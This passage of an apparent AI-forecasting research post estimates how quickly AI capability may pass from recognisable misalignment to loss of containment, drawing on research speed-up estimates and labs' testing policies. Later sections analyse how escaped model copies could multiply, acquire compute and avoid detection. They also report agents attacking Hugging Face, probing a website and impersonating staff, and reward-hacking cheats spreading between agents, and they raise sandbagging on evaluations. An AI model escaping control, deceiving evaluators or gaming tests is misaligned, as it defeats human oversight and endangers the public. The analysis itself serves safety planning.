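The 1.7 is a speedup that has already happened, whereas M is the rate of progress at the end of the window divided by the rate at its start. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast when the window opened and will make it 3.4 times as fast when the window closes, M is 2 and the window lasts 15 months. Entering 3.4 as M would give less than 12 months, but that would count the first 1.7 twice, because the 3.6-month doubling time already includes it.

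Dividing 3.6 months by 1.7 to get a doubling time of 2.1 months makes the same mistake, because it assumes that the measured trend contains none of the acceleration. The trend probably contains some of it, but not all. METR's doubling time comes from public models made by several developers, and some of those models came out before AI was much help with research. The current pace inside the leading companies could therefore be faster than one doubling every 3.6 months, though probably not 1.7 times as fast.

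### How productive would the researchers have to be?

Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation, and AI assistance mainly improves the algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half the growth in effective compute, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

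Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so that the rate of improvement in algorithms is proportional to

labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

With the same computing power, improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she roughly estimates that keeping up this pace would require ten times as much labour after several months. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day. Having ten times as many employees would help much less, because ten people working together do less than ten times the useful work of one.

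In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, Anthropic's staff said AI let them do their work 12 times as fast. The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli, who says METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, uses them to argue that the reported gains are implausible. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he calculates that if AI made every researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute than give up its best models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

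OpenAI asked its researchers that kind of question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. This implies that AI makes labour about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The survey measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so it leaves out whatever help researchers already had by then. It also concerns a different company, but it is better evidence than the Anthropic polls because respondents said what they would give up for the help.

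Other estimates fall between the two. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be more verbose. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to an earlier claim by Anthropic of a fourfold gain. It interprets the claim to mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one, and considers a gain that large very unlikely.

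The more important objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration but didn't rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, the rate of algorithmic improvement is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling experiment compute relative to its previous trend would then make algorithms improve about 1.37 times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no further help from AI. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

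Tadepalli has no measurements of this extra computing power and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. But the argument is plausible, and it changes the forecast because each more capable model can help build the next without new purchases, whereas more experiments need more chips. If AI caused less than half of the 0.9 increase, the research speed-up is below 1.45, and there is less reason to expect the pace to keep rising by itself. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, which would be surprising if better internal models had given its competitors a decisive lead in research.

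### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a model of how AI research might speed itself up. The model tracks coding and research taste, which is the ability to choose directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Better coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and better research taste makes each experiment more useful. The model uses four milestones to mark the stages of this speedup.

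| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional |

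The speed of the last stages depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. When the group published the model at the end of 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from the first milestone to the last in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years. The model's simulations ranged from a takeoff of a few months to an acceleration that stalled until companies had more computing power.

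Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder was late 2029 when the group's model came out. It had moved to mid-2028 by April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and to November 2027 by August. His two co-authors' August forecasts were later, at January 2029 and January 2030.

One of the August methods, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2, or a gain of 1 over working without AI, and thought this gain doubled every five months. An Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of about 20, or a gain of 19. Growing from a gain of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

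METR's findings at Anthropic then surprised the group. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a research speed-up of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They tried several methods:

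- Extrapolating research taste at the recent pace, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the full model that reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the forecast slower.

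These dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several use METR's assessment, Anthropic's data or both, so an error in either would shift those dates in the same direction. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder also moved by about two years in eight months, which is more than the 20-month window itself. The latest revision may therefore change again, in either direction.

The revision shortens the window in the running example even if progress doesn't accelerate before the new milestone. Suppose the window opened in November 2026 and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months until a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in September 2027. The horizon is then about 275 hours, and 2.9 doublings remain before the window closes. If progress immediately becomes five times as fast, those doublings take two months instead of ten. The window then closes in November 2027, after 12 months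 instead of 20, and three months before the correction arrives.

If the window closes when AI can automate research, we can calculate its length without time horizons. A Superhuman AI Researcher in September 2027 would arrive 14 months after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. A 15-month response that began with the incident would finish about a month too late.

### Older and newer forecasts

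Davidson's 2023 report attempted the same calculation earlier and estimated that going from 20% to full automation would take about three years. He divided AI research into many tasks, estimated how much more effective compute full automation would need, and let each automated task speed up the rest. With his original settings, the model predicted human-level AI around 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the same model predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

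Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a slow takeoff, has also shortened his forecast. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. His main short-term worry is that AI development is increasingly automated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

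In the running example, the pace of AI progress must reach about 3.2 times its starting level to shorten the window to 12 months. Reaching superintelligence within a year would require an even faster pace, because superintelligence is well beyond a year-long time horizon. Christiano's forecast therefore implies at least a one in three chance of acceleration that would leave too little time to finish a 15-month correction.

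Other forecasters are less confident that this will happen so soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that accelerating research produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both think either probability is high enough to justify a serious plan. The difference between 20% and 50% therefore probably doesn't change whether to prepare for a window of about a year.

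### What could hold the pace down

#### Diminishing returns

First, each advance tends to take more work than the last, so progress can slow down even when AI helps researchers a great deal. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon gives a company 60% more research effort, but the next doubling needs 44% more effort than the one before. The next doubling then takes 1.44/1.6, or 90%, as long, which is the same as s = 10%. If each doubling brought only 30% more effort, the next would take 11% longer, and the window would lengthen to 26 months.

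Cotra's argument about easy ideas has the same consequence. A company that became ten times as productive once and then stopped improving would slow down again as the remaining ideas became harder. It would keep its new pace only if AI's help kept growing. That may well happen, since each more capable model is usually a better researcher, but the past year's acceleration does not guarantee it.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for the first step greatly and for the other two slightly. In his view, the evidence points towards self-sustaining acceleration, but "it could still go either way".

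#### Computing power

Davidson finds computing power for experiments the most plausible limit on the pace of research. METR's results count against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. They don't test the moderate view that a shortage of computing power would keep the pace from rising beyond several times today's. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The labour-and-compute formulas can't settle the question either, because they allow any pace if there is enough labour.

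Such a ceiling would lengthen the window only slightly unless it took effect early. At M = 5, the running example's window lasts about 10 months. If a shortage of computing power kept the pace from exceeding three times its starting level, the window would last less than 11 months, because the doublings that the ceiling slows are already short. A ceiling of twice the starting pace would give 12 months. The limit would have to take effect at less than twice today's pace to preserve the usable window, and Davidson expects it later than that.

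Davidson notes that some better algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, which would tie progress to the size of training runs. For a related reason, Lifland and colleagues changed their model in August to include the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from better software. That made very fast takeoffs less likely.

#### Research judgement

AI could be excellent at running experiments but poor at choosing them. Models produced useless evaluation designs in METR's November tests, which suggests that this weakness persists. Lifland and colleagues' indirect estimate is more favourable to AI. Among the runs of their model that reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median run has AI's research taste already matching a median researcher's in September 2026, though this is well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

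The model derives that level of taste from the speed-up rather than from a direct measurement, so the estimate depends on METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration. If extra experiment compute explains more of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the data would also be consistent with AI having worse taste.

Better judgement would also ease a shortage of computing power. If AI chose experiments well enough for a company to learn as much from half as many, the effect would be like doubling the company's compute for experiments. Greenblatt's formula implies that algorithms would then improve about 1.37 times as fast.

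#### Skills outside research

Faster AI research might not speed up every dangerous skill equally. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slower progress often argue that the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that matches experts in every field depends on collecting data outside AI research. He finds this bottleneck plausible but takes no firm position on it, and METR's assessment contains no evidence for or against it. In the running example, a fivefold acceleration shortens the window from 20 months to 10 if containment fails through skills that improve along with AI research, such as hacking, but the window stays at 20 months if containment fails only through a skill that keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

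## How many model generations fit inside the window?

Developers release frontier models one at a time, so each new model, or generation, is a jump in capability over the last. If generations are g months apart, the window contains about W/g of them, and capability rises by g/T doublings with each one.

In the running example, W is 20 months and T is 3.6. The table shows three release schedules on the same trend. Its last two columns assume that releases fall at random relative to the two levels.

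| Months between generations | Generations in the window | Growth in time horizon per generation | Typical first model past 40 hours | Typical last model before 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8 or 9 | 1.6-fold | 51 hours | 1,570 hours |
| 6 | 3 or 4 | 3.2-fold | 71 hours | 1,120 hours |
| 12 | 1 or 2 | 10-fold | 127 hours | 630 hours |

The first row is closest to recent practice. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR published time horizons for five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, or about one every two months.

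Frequent releases give people more models on which to check a correction, but not more time to make it. In the running example, noticing and correcting a failure takes 15 months, during which six more generations appear if they come every 2.5 months. Once the correction is ready, about five months remain before the window closes. In that time, two more models will usually arrive if releases are 2.5 months apart, and one if they are six months apart. With yearly releases, there is a 56% chance that none will arrive.

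Small steps between models also make it more likely that lessons carry over to the dangerous system. With a release every 2.5 months, the last model people can contain is nearly as capable as the first they can't. With yearly releases, the last model people can contain can typically do tasks that take about 630 hours, and its successor can do tasks that take more than 6,000. Releasing less often while research continues at the same pace therefore makes the steps larger.

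### Overshoot

On average, the first model past the opening level arrives g/2 months after the smooth curve crosses that level and is half a jump beyond it. Whether those months of warning are lost depends on how the window closes.

If containment can fail only when a developer releases a new model, the closing date is also delayed by g/2 on average, so the average window is still 20 months. But each window lasts a whole number of generations. With yearly releases, it lasts 12 months about three times in ten and 24 months otherwise. The 12-month window closes three months before the correction is ready, and the 24-month window closes nine months after.

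If a model can escape during training or internal use, the window may close before any release. The public still can't see the first failure until a release, and that wait shortens the usable window by g/2 months, where g is the number of months between generations. The five-month usable window shrinks to about four months if generations come every 2.5 months and to two if they come every six. With yearly generations, the correction arrives about a month too late.

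The second case is more realistic for a loss of containment, since an AI can escape before it is released. But the public can also get a warning from an incident with an unreleased model, as it did in July 2026, and that would recover some of the lost time.

A single model generation can cross both levels if its jump in capability is wider than the window. In the running example, that would take a 50-fold jump, or more than 20 months between generations. A narrower window is much easier to miss. If misalignment became recognisable when AI could do four-week tasks, and containment failed at ten weeks, the window would last just under five months. A developer with six-month generations would have about a 20% chance of crossing both levels in a single release. With yearly generations, the chance would be 60%.

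### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5

These calculations assume equal jumps between generations, but real jumps vary. On the 3.6-month trend, the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 should have brought 0.7 doublings, but METR's central estimates were 1.3 doublings apart. A jump that size would take a model from four-week tasks almost to ten-week tasks.

The true jump could have been much smaller or larger. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 was exactly right, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 allows anything between 0.1 and 3.8 doublings. The upper end is two thirds of the doublings needed to get from a week to a year.

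In January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By February, Opus 4.6 had already accounted for more than half of the doublings needed to reach that median. Cotra looked at the tasks themselves rather than taking METR's estimate for the model literally. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

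In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November trend implies 50 to 65 hours, so her January range was probably too low and her March guess probably too high. A single model generation is weak evidence of the underlying pace, even when the model is clearly impressive.

Measurements of the next jumps are worse. METR's results above 16 hours are unreliable, so they give no dependable figure for the jump from Opus 4.6 to the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

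METR could not put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. It judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. It also thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That is reassuring about Mythos 5, but tests that cannot establish an upper limit could also miss a jump well above the trend. Evaluators need to measure the size of such a jump, and their hardest tasks may no longer be hard enough to do so.

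GPT-6 Astra shows that the model that prompts a warning can also be the one that crosses the threshold. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework because Astra had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had put the model at that level. OpenAI found this out before releasing Astra, which left time for stronger safeguards, but people outside the company had only a couple of weeks between hearing that the model was close to the Critical level and hearing that it had reached it.

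### Could the last step be the largest?

Cotra gives a reason AI might cross the final part of the window quickly. Few year-long projects are a single task in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. Most large software projects consist of pieces that take a few weeks each. If every long project could be divided like this, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do the pieces, relying on good records instead of any one agent's memory.

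Succeeding consistently is harder than succeeding half the time. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, AI would need a 50% time horizon of about 320 hours, because the 50% horizon is usually about four times the 80% horizon. AI would reach that level 11 months after the window opened. The model that reached it could also take on year-long projects, so the window would close nine months early.

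Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a long project rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for agents without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. If the same ratio held for a year-long project, AI would need a horizon of about 670 hours. The window would then last just under 15 months, which is about as long as it takes to notice and correct a failure.

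METR's definition of a long task excludes work that splits easily into smaller tasks, but an escape might split easily, since the plan could have separate parts such as finding computers, breaking into them and earning money.

### Buffers in the early testing rules

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) noted that companies train models in discrete sizes and that testing a model partway through training is difficult. A model could therefore pass a dangerous level of capability before anyone checked. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

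The company also designed its tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold increase in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. If a model reached the warning level before the required protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

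The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, took a similar approach. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design the tests to flag a model before it came within either interval of a critical level, so the buffer equaled the gap between tests.

If b is the buffer and i is the interval, both as multiples of effective compute, the average number of scheduled tests inside the buffer is

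log b / log i

For Anthropic's rule this is log 6 / log 4, or about 1.3, so the rule guaranteed one test, and a second would fall inside the buffer about 29% of the time. Google's rule guaranteed exactly one. In the worst case, Anthropic's single test would come when the model was still 1.5-fold growth away from the critical level, while Google's would come just as the model reached it.

One guaranteed test is enough only if it detects the danger. Evaluators may fail to bring out a model's full ability, or a misaligned model may underperform on purpose. If Anthropic's first test inside the buffer missed the danger, there was a 71% chance that the model would pass the dangerous level before the next test. The 2023 policy suggested that more dangerous models might need tests at every twofold rise. Testing that often would guarantee two tests within a sixfold buffer, so evaluators would have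 a second chance if the first test missed the danger.

The three-month rule added tests when compute grew slowly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months and contains at least three quarterly tests. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the buffer lasts less than five months. That guarantees only one quarterly test, which might come three months in and leave less than two months to act on the result.

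Testing takes up some of that time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and staff have to review suspected cheating. METR also skips models when it is short of capacity. If a generation lasts 2.5 months, skipping one model leaves five months between measurements, and the time horizon grows by an average of 1.4 doublings between them instead of 0.7.

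### What the rules require in 2026

The fixed buffers did not last. According to Anthropic's review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one domain, it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

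In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement and extended the testing interval from three months to six. It had found that testing every three months pushed staff to run tests often rather than improve them. Testing less often is reasonable if the old tests were poor, but models can change a lot between tests when progress is fast. In the running example, the number of scheduled tests during the window falls from 6 or 7 to 3 or 4, and the time horizon grows 3.2-fold between tests instead of 1.8-fold.

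The version that took effect in July 2026 does not specify any multiple of effective compute. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

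These triggers suit uneven progress better than a fixed schedule does, because a large jump triggers an analysis whenever it happens. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and staff can already be using an internal model when the 30 days begin. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of frontier models grows by about a fifth in 30 days. The rule makes people more likely to learn about a jump, but doesn't ensure that they do so before the model is in use.

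Google has also moved away from fixed numbers. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another only if they have become capable enough to undermine the earlier safety case. Google still sets alert thresholds to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment, and says it may test more often if models improve too quickly for the buffer this provides. The framework doesn't specify the size of that buffer, so outsiders can't calculate how many tests it guarantees. Google runs lighter checks on models as it finishes training them, but it ties the full assessment to external release, which could be too late for a model able to escape from inside the company.

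OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put a check before the jump as well as after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release, so new precautions would apply as more people gained access to a model.

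In November, OpenAI went further and called for standards that all leading developers would share. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each successive threshold before continuing. One proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

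Developers can measure perplexity throughout a model's initial training, so a perplexity threshold could stop a run before the full jump happened. It would be less useful during reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. The spacing of thresholds would matter as much as the position of the first. Guaranteeing two checks inside the running example's window would require thresholds no more than 2.8 doublings of task length apart, or about a sevenfold increase.

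## Does the number of running copies bring the closing level nearer?

Every closing level so far describes what one AI system can do, but people trying to contain a misaligned model would have to deal with all of its running copies at once. Copies can search many networks in parallel for a weak point. If defenders shut some down, the others can start replacements. A large group can also watch for rare openings, such as an hour when an administrator leaves an account unlocked.

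Copies can also pool what they learn, so many copies of a model might be able to escape even if a single copy could not. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reproduces one agent's reasoning as it used exploits that other agents had suggested.

### How many copies could run?

The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing power divided by the amount one copy uses. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one Nvidia GB300 chip can serve 57.5 agents running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the older H200 can serve only 1.4. A thousand GB300s could therefore run 57,500 copies.

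*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases a worldwide estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. The chips built from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 57.5 copies per GB300, that implies about 33 million GB300s.

The most capable models need far more computing power per copy. Li and Bye estimate that copies of these models running nonstop on the same hardware would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, that is 33 to 167 million copies, or one to five per chip.

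No misaligned model would control all of these chips. One inside a company might reach a share of that company's computers, while one that had escaped would start with almost none. But a thousandth of the chips would run at least 33,000 copies of a frontier model, compared with about 1,200 agents in the July message exchange.

### Adding copies to the model

Suppose containment fails when

H × n^a

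passes a fixed value. H is the time horizon, n is the number of copies working together, and a is the worth of extra copies. If a is 0, extra copies add nothing. If a is 1, doubling the number of copies is worth as much as doubling the time horizon. If a is 0.5, it takes four times as many copies to match one doubling of the horizon.

Let Tn be the number of months in which n doubles. Each month brings 1/T doublings of H and 1/Tn doublings of n, so the whole quantity doubles 1/T + a/Tn times a month. The window still takes N doublings to close, which gives

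W = N / (1/T + a/Tn)

In the running example, with a = 0.5 and Tn = 6 months, the window shrinks from 20 months to about 16, and less than one month of it is usable. When it closes, there are six times as many copies, and each can do tasks of about 810 hours, below the original closing level of 2,000.

The six-month doubling time in the example is close to the measured ones. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. These rates correspond to doubling times of 5.4 and 8.7 months. The table shows the window in months for all three doubling times.

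| Doubling time of copies (months) | a = 0 | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 20 | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| 6.0 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| 8.7 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 14 |

The value chosen for *a* matters more than the growth rate chosen. If copies double every six months, the usable window disappears when *a* reaches about 0.6. If each new frontier model needs more computing power per copy than the last, the number of frontier copies will grow more slowly than capacity, and the window will be somewhat longer.

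The starting number of copies can matter even more than growth in that number. In the formula, 2,000 hours is the closing level for however many copies are working together when the window opens. Suppose instead that it is the closing level for a single copy, and that 700 are already working together. With a = 0.5, the 700 copies have the same effect as a 26-fold increase in time horizon, so containment would fail when AI could do tasks of about 76 hours. The window would last less than three months. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the same value of a holds from one copy to 700. Still, a closing level given in hours is incomplete without the number of copies it applies to.

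### How much is an extra copy worth?

The value of a is close to zero when each step of a task depends on the one before, as in METR's debugging example. It is higher when the work can be split up, as in a search for badly protected computers, because each network is a separate target.

It can even be slightly above 1. Suppose that escape requires a plan that would take an expert a year, and that one successful copy can free the rest. On the simplified curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon has about a 2% chance of success. If 35 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. A single copy would need a 2,000-hour horizon, 50 times as long, to have the same chance.

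Real copies are less useful than that because they tend to fail on the same tasks, as GPT-5's repeated attempts did. A failed attempt can also expose the whole group. If a developer responds to one failed escape by shutting down every copy, extra careless copies reduce the chance of escape, and *a* could be negative. At *a* = −0.25, the window would last 24 months.

Research on agent groups doesn't settle the value of a. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay explosive progress even after AI automates research. Cotra and Greenblatt use exponents of 0.5 and 0.55 for research labour in their models, a loose precedent for a = 0.5. But all of this concerns finding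 new ideas, and an escape that relied on known methods would probably be easier to divide among copies than research is.

### What cheaper copies change

The cost of running a model of fixed ability is falling quickly. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026), a summary of work for Epoch AI. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents.

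At that rate, a fixed budget buys twice as many copies about every 3.2 months. Using 3.2 months as Tn would shorten the window to 13 months, but that would be a mistake, because the cost trend applies to copies of the same ability, whereas H in the formula is the time horizon of the newest model, which is usually expensive to run. On a fixed budget, copies of the model that opened the window would take about three years to meet the closing condition on their own at a = 0.5, and the newest models would meet it before then.

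Cheaper copies matter more when cost is what keeps a dangerous model rare. The cost of matching a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The number of copies that a fixed budget buys therefore doubles in about two months at first and in more than five months later on. If only one company could afford to run thousands of copies of a dangerous model, cost would probably not stop others for long.

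Some of the fall in price wouldn't help an escaped AI. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition removes it. An AI running itself on rented or stolen chips would need just as much hardware after the premium disappeared. The pace of the fall also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that prices fall 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold for another.

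### Could escaped copies keep themselves running?

METR has described a threat it calls rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire money and computing power and use them to run more copies of themselves. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thinks authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down groups of copies that run in secret. METR still gave low priority to setting a test threshold for this threat and concentrated on general autonomy and the ability to adapt, which many other dangers also require.

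Whether such a population grows depends on how fast it gains and loses copies. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy can pay for in a month, and l the proportion that defenders shut down in a month. If both rates stay constant and b is larger, the population doubles every

ln 2 / (b − l)

months. Doubling every six months requires b to exceed l by about 0.12. Defenders could stop that growth by shutting down an extra 12% of the copies each month, so they don't have to find every copy. They do have to keep finding them, and a stable population could still do harm.

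How hard the copies are to find depends on how much hardware each one needs. By Wccftech's figures, a megawatt of electricity can power about 61,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, over ten thousand times as much, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One megawatt would therefore probably not be noticeable in total electricity use. Copies of a frontier model that fits only one to five copies on a chip would be easier to notice, because the same number of copies would need at least ten times the power.

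Money and chips are more reliable limits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage of computing power, especially for the long-running work that agents do, and higher prices for frontier models. An escaped AI would compete for chips with companies such as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It could steal access to chips instead of paying, but theft gives their owners a reason to investigate.

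A misaligned model inside a developer would not have to buy anything. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company answered a detailed questionnaire about how it used AI agents. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. METR did not think the agents had the means to go much further.

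There is less evidence about copies outside a company. Agents have shown some of the behaviour such copies would need. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026, during an outside organisation's alignment tests, agents probed Epoch AI's website for flaws and impersonated its staff, though they did not reach any private data. Impersonation might help an AI open an account with a company that rents out chips, but it would be much harder to pay the bills every month while people tried to close the account.

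Copies split into many small groups are harder to find but also harder to coordinate, and their communication can expose them. The July agents found one another through a software repository that OpenAI ran for them. Redwood Research reports that agents noticed traces of what others had fetched from it. Such activity leaves records, but in July OpenAI did not recognise their significance in time.

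### Would the copies fail together?

Defenders can run copies too. If they add AI guards as fast as the misaligned copies multiply, and each guard is as effective as an attacker, the value that H × n^a must pass rises in step with the number of attackers. The extra term in the formula then cancels, and the window returns to 20 months. This works only if the guards stay reliable when the attackers misbehave, which is doubtful if both are copies of the same model.

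*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

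When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic checker had accepted it. Of the agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat, and one such example was usually enough.

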